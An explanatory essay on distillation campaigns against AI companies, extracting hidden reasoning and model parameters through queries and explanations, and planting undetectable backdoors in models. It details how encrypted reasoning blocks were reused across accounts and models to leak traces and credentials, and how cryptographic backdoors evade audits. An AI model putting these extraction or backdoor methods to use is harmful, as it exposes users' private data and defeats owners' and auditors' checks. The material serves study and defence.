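In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities.

| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | Abilities that Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other models' answers; politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
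| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations of the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check it.

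Other American companies made similar complaints that month. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The US government's NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For example, the agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They call distillation the core of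 these companies' development strategy.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. A ministry spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*). This argument does little to settle the dispute, because Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the false accounts, the breach of the terms of service and the use of a competitor's model without permission. None of the six companies appears to have answered the agencies' list publicly in any detail.

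The advisory has weaknesses of its own. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates as written are inconsistent. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

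Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much distillation contributed to their models. The agencies say it shortened development and cut costs, but they don't estimate either effect. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It competes with those companies and supports export controls on chips, and it argued that the campaigns made those controls more necessary. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide, since DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, and training on a few well-chosen traces may improve a model more than training on many routine answers.

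Panfilov and colleagues found a hint that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output. When they began Kimi's reasoning with a short piece of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, the rest of its reasoning and its visible answer both became more like Claude's, and some answers were almost identical. But language models readily continue in whatever style they are given, and Panfilov and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

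### Checking who the customer is

The most direct control is to refuse suspicious customers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its February post says that laboratories there buy access from proxy services, which resell it through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

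Such networks also weaken rate limits. If 16 million exchanges were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account would have about 670. Many programmers who use Claude honestly would exceed that within months, so a cap low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would stop them too. Caps would have worked better against Moonshot, which Anthropic says used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of more than 3,400 each.

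The agencies recommend more specific checks, such as looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, or subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could produce. They say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. These checks make a campaign more expensive because its organisers have to buy more accounts and use each one less.

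Stricter identity checks would also make it harder for honest people to sign up. Anthropic tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters had most often exploited those routes, but people in these groups also have good reasons to want easy access. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A company also loses money when it turns distillers away. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing them trillions of tokens.

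### Looking for patterns in the queries

An owner can also look for customers whose queries suggest copying. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2018, was an early system that did this for image classifiers. Copying methods at the time often made new pictures by shifting earlier ones by a fixed amount, as Papernot and colleagues did when training a substitute model to read digits.

PRADA measures the distance between each new picture and the most similar earlier one from the same customer that received the same label. Ordinary pictures differ in many unrelated ways, so their distances roughly follow a bell curve. Each generated picture is about one shift away from an earlier picture, so the distances bunch together. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that a customer's distances are too far from a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues reported that it detected every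 earlier extraction attack they tried, with no false alarms.

In the same study, attackers who didn't know the target's architecture could generally still make a good copy if they chose a substitute model at least as complex as the target, so keeping the architecture secret gave the owner little extra protection.

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can send filler pictures until the distances between queries look normal, though this takes more queries. Splitting the queries among many accounts leaves the test fewer to examine on each. PRADA is also weak against someone who copies a model using ordinary photographs, since the distances between their queries may look like any other customer's.

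This problem is worse for language models, because a distiller can ask the same questions as honest customers. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is not evidence of copying, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts as well as examining single requests, and shares what it learns with other laboratories and cloud providers.

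By October, Anthropic had added classifiers that look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. 许 reports that they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That rate is low, but extraction attempts may also be rare. If they made up one request in 1,000, a classifier that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other requests would still block about as many legitimate requests as extraction attempts. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that these classifiers block. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but customers also pay when the classifiers block their legitimate requests by mistake.

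### Making the answers less precise

An owner who can't identify copiers can make every answer less useful for copying. For example, an outsider could recover the weights of the two-input logistic regression exactly from three probabilities, 0.269, 0.5 and 0.119. If the owner rounds these to one decimal place, the outsider sees 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and calculates weights of about 0.85 and −1.35 instead of 1 and −1.

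Rounding slows the copying of this model but doesn't prevent it, because the outsider can undo most of its effect by sending more queries. The rounded answer changes from 0.3 to 0.2 when the true probability crosses 0.25, and the outsider can find that point with the same halving search that works on labels. The crossing again gives an exact equation, and a few more crossings give the weights.

Adding noise to the logits can hide a language model's width, but it doesn't hinder a student model that trains only on written answers. To hinder this kind of copying, the owner would have to make the text itself less informative, which is why companies show summaries in place of reasoning traces.

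The US agencies also suggest subtly altering the responses when the owner suspects distillation. A distiller who doesn't notice may train on bad data and waste the money spent on the campaign. But the same advisory says that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If the owner's suspicion is wrong, altered answers are also worse for the customer than an open refusal. An honest customer who is refused can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may act on it.

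### Watermarks

A watermark may let the owner prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, a secret key determines a new split of the vocabulary into green and red halves before each word, and the model slightly favours the green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words and see that there are more than chance would produce.

A student trained on this text can pick up a faint version of the same preference. Suppose it chooses green words 51% of the time. In 100,000 words, chance would give about 50,000 green ones, with a typical variation of 158. The student's 51,000 is more than six times that far from the average, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. Sander and colleagues reported in 2024 that, with access to the student's weights, they could detect training on watermarked text with high confidence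 even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so an American company that had watermarked its output could run this kind of test on them.

A distiller can weaken the mark by having another model reword the text before training, since rewording replaces many of the green words, though this costs money and may introduce errors. Even if the owner clearly detects the mark, the student already has the abilities, and the owner still needs a court or government willing to act.

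### Answers designed to teach badly

Some researchers have tried to produce reasoning that is useful to a reader but bad for a student. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed a method called antidistillation sampling. Before the teacher writes each token, the method estimates how much a student would be harmed by training on each candidate, using a small stand-in model as the student. It then favours the harmful candidates. If p is the teacher's ordinary probability for a token and h is the estimated harm, the new probability q is

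$$q(token) \propto p(token)\, e^{\lambda h(token)}$$

The number λ controls how much the owner distorts the text. Suppose two tokens would both lead to the right answer. The first has a probability of 60% and a harm of 0, and the second has a probability of 40% and a harm of 1. Setting λ to 1 raises the second token's probability from 40% to about 64%. Repeated over a long trace, such changes can make the text much less useful for training another model while the final answers stay mostly correct.

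The method depends on how well the stand-in predicts what will harm the real student. The distiller can also change the text before training on it, either by having another model rewrite each trace in plainer steps or by keeping the question and correct answer and generating new reasoning to connect them. The team that questioned GPT-5.4 mini did something close to this when it trained on guessed reasoning, and its student scored 7.6 points higher than one trained on answers alone. In 2026, Haghifam and co-authors studied students that adapt to such defences. An owner who tests a defence only against a student that copies the text word for word repeats the mistake that Athalye and colleagues found in defences against adversarial examples.

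### How outsiders read the encrypted reasoning

The largest American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hide their models' full reasoning from customers and outside researchers, showing customers a summary or nothing. But a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, and storing every customer's reasoning traces would take a lot of space. The companies therefore sent each trace to the customer as encrypted text. The customer couldn't read it but returned it with the next message, and the company's servers decrypted it for the model.

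In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that a customer could reuse these blocks in a different session, or use blocks from another customer's account. Each company seemed to use a single key for all its customers. With some exceptions, such as the traces of Claude Fable 5, a customer could also give a block to a different model from the same company. This let the researchers give a well-protected model's trace to a weaker model and get the weaker model to repeat it.

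The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, but they could check its length. Companies charge for reasoning by the token, so every answer comes with a count of the reasoning tokens the model produced. For all the models tested, the recovered text was close to that length on most of 120 programming problems. A matching length doesn't show that every word is right, but invented text would be unlikely to match so often. At ordinary prices, decoding 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720.

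The flaw exposed customers as well as companies. Programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, and many of these still contained encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks. In total they recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information. Those from genuine users included 62 keys to online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. (Many of the other items came from test sessions with made-up people.)

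In the genuine sessions, 64 of the 704 private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others from text that the user had deleted before publishing. Users sometimes caused a leak by asking an agent to remove private details from a session, because the agent then listed those details in its hidden reasoning. The encryption kept users from checking this reasoning before they published it, but a stranger with an ordinary account could have decoded it.

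The cryptographer Matthew Green had told the companies in May that the blocks could be moved between conversations. By Green's account, they didn't accept that this had security implications. The companies acknowledged the later report from Panfilov and colleagues. The attacks then stopped working, and by August the researchers could no longer reproduce their main results.

The service would read the encrypted text for anyone who presented it, so nobody had to break the cipher or steal a key. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle protect the key, but here an attacker could use the key without having it. Tying each block to one customer and one conversation stops attackers from moving it between models, but the model that continues the conversation must still be able to read its earlier reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call such text "semi-hidden" at best, unless the model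 can resist every attempt to make it repeat the text.

### Extraction after the repairs

Other people were exploiting the same weakness while the researchers were testing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort that began in the first week of July to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI says the operators got the text by manipulating the models into reproducing it, not by breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

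Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could help solve distillation. The campaign peaked over the next two days. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). That is about four requests each, far too few for any rate limit to catch. These requests were attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. It judged that people connected with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, which is again one company's accusation against a competitor.

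OpenAI and Anthropic then restricted what customers can do with encrypted reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models tie each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it and discard the trace if anyone changes an earlier message. Older, less protected models can no longer read newer models' reasoning. Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the history of a conversation with its latest models, and limited the use of Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning to the organisation that had requested it.

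These changes inconvenience honest developers, who often shorten long conversations to save money. If they do this by editing earlier messages, GPT-6.2 has to reason again from scratch, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answers worse. OpenAI's own tool for shortening conversations keeps the later reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that early evidence suggests the new methods cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. This can only cover the distillers Anthropic knows about, and what remains may still be useful. If a campaign the size of MiniMax's lost 99% of its 13 million exchanges, it would keep 130,000, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's reduction refers to tokens of reasoning.)

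OpenAI published more detailed results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It had six AI models attack its own. Each attacker saw only what an outside customer would see and adjusted its approach in response to the answers. The table, based on figures in 日本時事新聞, shows how often the attackers extracted reasoning on average.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated safeguards |
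|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the companies had blocked the attack that Panfilov and colleagues reported. The 54.0% success rate therefore shows that other methods still worked. At these rates, 16,000 attempts would have produced about 8,600 traces with the original safeguards and 32 with the new ones.

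The improvement looks large even allowing for the way OpenAI measured it. The two columns compare different models as well as different safeguards, so the safeguards may not explain all of it. An average over six attackers can also obscure one that does better than the rest, and people may find methods that none of the six tried. OpenAI did not report how often the new safeguards block legitimate requests, so it is hard to judge the trade-off behind the 0.2% figure.

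### What a student loses without the traces

OpenAI also tested how much it gains by protecting the exact traces. It had an Astra-class model work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the full reasoning and one on the summaries that customers see. It then briefly trained both with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. The tests measured how well each student could find and exploit software flaws. These are the scores when each student could use up to about 520,000 tokens of reasoning.

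| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests at both stages. OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces limits how much ability a copier can acquire, including abilities that go beyond the tasks in the traces. But the advantage disappeared when the students had only about 16,000 tokens for reasoning. Under that limit, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the student trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps the full traces had taught that student to reason at greater length than the limit allowed. OpenAI says it will repeat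 the experiment with other students and training methods.

Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the traces did. After it, the student with only summaries scored about 6 points higher on ExploitBench and 17 points higher on SEC-bench Pro than the student with full traces had scored before it. A company without the traces can therefore make up much of the loss with its own training, if it has the computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington research group CNAS, says that export controls have left Chinese developers with a large and growing shortage of computing power, so hiding the traces may slow them more than it would slow an American rival.

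## Whether explanations weaken a hidden model, and whether inscrutability protects one

Someone copying a model learns more from its reasoning traces and answers together than from its answers alone. The same problem arises when a lender or hospital explains its model's decisions, because an attacker then gets some account of what produced the label or score as well as the label or score itself.

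### When the explanation is a gradient

Many explanation tools start from the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, because the gradient shows which parts of the input mattered most. For a photograph, software can display the gradient as a heat map. If a model only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, the gradient is the list of weights for every input.

Logistic regression also converts the total into a probability p, so its gradient is

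$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(w_1, w_2)$$

The outsider in the earlier example needed three queries to recover a hidden model with weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −1. If the owner also returns gradients as explanations, one query is enough. The outsider sends (1, 0) and gets back a probability of 0.5 and a gradient of (0.25, −0.25). Dividing the gradient by 0.5 × 0.5 gives the weights. A probability of 0.5 means the total is zero, so the bias must be −1. For a model that reads pictures of 784 pixels, one query replaces hundreds.

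Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The attacker picks a random line through the space of inputs and keeps halving it until two neighbouring points have different gradients, which means a neuron has switched on or off between them. The difference between the gradients gives that neuron's weights up to scale and sign, as it did at the bends in the toy network. The attacker then finds the signs by solving linear equations.

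Milli and colleagues proved that recovering a network with one hidden layer from its gradients takes on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden neurons. The query count doesn't depend on the number of inputs because each answer contains a whole gradient. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 weights, and each gradient and score together contain 785 numbers, so an attacker needs at least roughly 100 answers. With scores alone, the minimum is roughly 78,500. The proof assumes that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others', which limits it to networks with no more hidden neurons than inputs.

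For deeper networks, the team trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. On handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, copying a similar network took 100 queries instead of 10,000, but for two larger networks gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients also helped when the queries were random noise. A copy trained on 10 noise images with gradients read digits with 84% accuracy, compared with 71% for one trained on 10,000 noise images without gradients.

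These copies were accurate but not exact, and most had the same design as the original. The service was also hypothetical and returned raw gradients to anyone who asked. Processing the gradients before returning them may not protect the model much, though. When Milli and colleagues tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy versions of a picture to make a clearer heat map, the copies were practically as good.

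*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, the attacker had no pictures and generated them while copying a CIFAR-10 classifier. Gradients reduced the queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million. At Google's 2016 price for queries, that would lower the cost from $10,000 to $1,250.

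### Telling people what would have changed the answer

People who are refused a loan are more likely to get a counterfactual explanation than a gradient, which few of them would want. An example of a counterfactual explanation is "we would have approved you if your income had been €300 a month higher". The EU's top court suggested something similar for CK, the customer refused a phone contract.

A counterfactual is useful to an attacker because it lies just across the border between two labels, and an attacker with labels alone has to search for such points. In the logistic regression above, the border is the line x₁ − x₂ = 1. Suppose the attacker sends (1, 1), which the model refuses, and the owner returns the nearest point on the border, (1.5, 0.5). The shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, so the change of (0.5, −0.5) shows that the weights are in the ratio 1 to −1. The point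 itself then fixes the bias, so the attacker can recover the entire border from one exact counterfactual.

Real explanations are less exact, and most models are more complex. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) tested small neural networks trained on three public datasets. The networks predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult Income), whether an offender will reoffend (COMPAS), and whether a credit card customer will fail to pay (Default Credit). The table shows how often copies gave the same answer as the original when the attacker didn't know the original's architecture.

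| Dataset | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92% | 95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 90% | 93% | 85% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 98% | 98% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The last column makes labels look less useful than they are. The label-only copy for Adult Income predicted income correctly 76% of the time, about the same as predicting $50,000 or less for everyone, since roughly 76% of the people in that dataset earn that amount. The Default Credit copy has the same problem. A better-trained copy would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, 1,000 queries is a small number for a copy that agrees with the original 95% of the time.

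The attacker needed some idea of what real applicants look like. With random made-up records, agreement on Adult Income was only about 85%. Copies improved when the owner returned several different counterfactuals for each record. This also helps applicants most, because it gives them a choice of what to change.

An owner would struggle to spot this attack. The attacker can choose all 1,000 records in advance and make them look like ordinary applications, so systems such as PRADA have little to detect. The attacker can also spread the records over many accounts. In practice, the attack depends on whether the service will explain any record that someone types in. A lender that explains one refusal to one applicant reveals far less about its model than a website that lets visitors test as many imaginary applicants as they like.

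Decision trees are more vulnerable. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used counterfactuals to recover exact copies of decision trees and random forests (collections of trees), often with far fewer queries than an earlier method needed.

### What explanations reveal about people

Some explanations also reveal whose records the model was trained on. In logistic regression, the gradient is the weights multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the gradient shrinks about 25-fold. Predictions tend to be more confident for training records, because training pushes the decision boundary away from them. An attacker can therefore guess that a record with a small gradient was in the training data.

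*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested such guesses on sets in which half the records came from the training data. The attack worked on customers' shopping histories and on records of Texas hospital stays. It did no better than chance on records of diabetes patients and on Adult Income, probably because those models were about as accurate on new records as on old ones. It also failed on small photographs, where gradients differ too much between pictures.

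An attacker who already knew how wrong the model was about each record gained nothing from the explanation, and an attacker with only the model's probabilities did nearly as well. So this leak matters most for a service that hides its scores but publishes gradients. SmoothGrad made the attack no better than guessing but had hardly hindered copying in the experiments by Milli and colleagues, so a change to an explanation can protect the people in the training data without protecting the model from being copied.

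Another kind of explanation discloses the training records that most influenced a decision. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the whole training set from such explanations on some datasets. Unusual records influence a model more, so people from minorities faced a higher risk of having their records revealed.

An explanation can even expose the person it was written for. Shapley values are a popular way to divide a score among the inputs. In a simple linear model, an input's Shapley value is

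$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where x̄ᵢ is the average value of that input. Suppose each euro of monthly income adds 0.002 to a credit score and the average income is €3,000. If a customer's report says that income changed their score by −1.2, anyone who knows the model can work out that the customer earns €2,400. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof of exact recovery for linear models and approximate versions of the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker needs a report that the customer has shared or someone has stolen, so limits on queries to the model do little to prevent it.

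### Giving less away

The simplest defence is a coarser explanation. An owner could say that the first input counted in the applicant's favour and the second against, which gives an attacker the signs of the two weights but not their sizes. The applicant also learns less, because they no longer know how much would have to change.

Other defences alter the numbers in an explanation. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested 15 explanation methods, modifying some of them by capping extreme values, leaving out some values or adding noise. According to Oksuz and colleagues, these measures reduced leakage about which records were in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But the tests didn't cover model copying, and a defence against one attack may not work against another. In a different study, small changes to the explanations lowered the accuracy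 of copied models by no more than 0.65 percentage points.

An owner can also give explanations only to verified customers asking about their own records. This is compatible with the EU ruling and makes bulk collection harder, but it doesn't stop someone with many false identities or attackers who produce their own explanations. Some attackers in the review trained a substitute model on the target's predictions and generated explanations from the substitute. These explanations gave them part of the advantage of real ones.

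Explaining a model therefore does conflict with hiding it, but how much depends on the explanation. If a model is small, returning exact gradients for any input amounts to publishing it. A short, plain account of one decision, which is what the EU court asked for, reveals very little.

### Interpretability tools and the outsider

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network reaches its answers, mostly by reading its activations, the values it computes internally. An ordinary interface doesn't return activations, so these methods don't directly help an attacker who can only query the model, but they do help its owner. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on reading activations to catch misbehaviour that a model never mentions in its text, a check that a customer could not run.

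Outsiders can use the tools on a model of their own, but what they learn applies to the hidden model only if the two are alike inside. If an attacker extracts a small ReLU network exactly, the copy has the same neurons as the original, apart from their order and scale, so the tools work just as well on it. A distilled copy is a worse guide because it learned to produce similar text but may compute it differently, possibly with a different architecture.

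The gap is narrowest when the hidden model is a modified version of one that anyone can download. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that further training reuses functions that a model's neurons already had. If a company retrained an open model and kept the result private, an outsider could study the original's neurons, write prompts that activate the interesting ones, and try those prompts on the private version, but couldn't see which neurons the company's training had changed. For the leading closed models, there may be no closely related open model to study. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that outsiders don't know whether the latest tools work on architectures that laboratories keep private.

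### Stealing what nobody understands

Inscrutability does nothing to stop theft. A thief with the weights and architecture can run a model, retrain it or compute its gradients without knowing what its neurons do, since the owner also runs it largely without that knowledge. At most, inscrutability hides the know-how used to build the model, because the weights don't record how the owner chose the data or planned the training.

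Inscrutability can, however, protect a dishonest builder from the people who use the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The model is accurate, but the firm has given it a backdoor, a secret way to change the decision on any application. The firm then sells applicants tiny edits, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

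One of their backdoors can be added to any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The firm adds a signature checker that treats most of the application as the message and its least important digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. A bank that can only send queries has practically no chance of guessing a valid signature, so it will almost certainly never see the backdoor triggered. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

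If the bank has the weights, it may notice the signature checker, though it still can't trigger it. This supports the auditors who say that queries are not enough. But Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights, the architecture and the training data.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

That backdoor works on a method called random Fourier features, which sets the first layer of a network at random and trains only the output layer. The network's decision is the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

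$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest firm draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a bell curve. The dishonest firm picks a secret list of numbers k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn, and cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, so every term in the sum changes sign. A total of −0.3 becomes 0.3, which turns a refusal into an approval.

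The doctored random numbers look genuine to anyone without k. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient test to tell doctored numbers from genuine ones would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers think these problems are hard enough to base encryption on. The firm can prove that it followed the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, because it tampered only with the random numbers.

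The construction has limits. Anyone who sees one application before and after the edit can subtract one from the other to find k and then change any decision. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Most modern networks train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor could survive that. Researchers are now working past these restrictions, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes provably undetectable backdoors in image classifiers that someone else has already trained.

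An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a much weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels some training examples according to a secret rule, so that the model learns to misbehave whenever the rule applies. If the model can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor never forms. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker created a backdoor with a simple secret rule and the defender recovered the rule, but neither succeeded with a cryptographically hard one. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to find.

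The bank could also protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the firm used them, though such proofs take much more work than the training alone. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor with queries alone. Suppose the correct answers follow a rule f that only multiplies and adds, with no constant. Then for any random r,

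$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. This works only when the correct answer for x equals the correct answer for x + r minus the one for r, and there is no obvious rule of this kind for labelling photographs of cats and dogs.

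### Scrambling a model's code

An honest owner might want to make a model inscrutable by scrambling it so that customers can run it on their own machines but can't work out its contents. Programmers call this obfuscation. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) explains that the ideal is a "virtual black box", where having the scrambled program is no more useful than being able to query the original.

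Barak and co-authors proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof constructs a program that returns a secret reply when given a secret password. The program also accepts other programs as input, runs them on the password, and outputs a further secret if they return the right reply. Someone who can only query the program can't guess the password or write a program that passes this test. But anyone who has the code, however scrambled, already has a program that passes, and can obtain the further secret by giving the program its own code as input.

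This program is artificial, and the theorem doesn't rule out scrambling particular kinds of function. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) gives the example of point functions, which respond to a single secret input, as a password check does.

Even a perfect virtual black box has to answer queries, so scrambling can't protect the many machine learning models that can be reconstructed from queries, such as the logistic regression. An attacker who has the scrambled code can also query their own copy without fees, rate limits or logs. The label-only attack on one layer of a small network, which would have cost about $900,000 in queries, would then take only computing time.

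A weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, may be achievable for all programs. It guarantees that if two programs of similar size always give the same output for the same input, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) shows that a firm could use this to hide a backdoor in a network even if it published the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this works only if honest firms scramble their networks too. The scrambling is still far too slow for practical use. If it became practical, a bank would have reason to distrust a supplier that insisted on it.

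### How hard are networks to understand?

How hard an ordinary network is to read also depends on the reader's tools, and some researchers now think they overestimated the difficulty. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as a sign of superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, studying neurons individually would reveal little.

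In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata found that 99–100% of them were easy to interpret after later improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately.

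Others have found supporting evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, switched off about 92% of the neurons in the selected parts of a language model at each token, and the model's error rose by only 2.9%. In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron helped to produce the name "John" for both the author of a Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Anyone who studied only the neuron's inputs would have thought it had two jobs.

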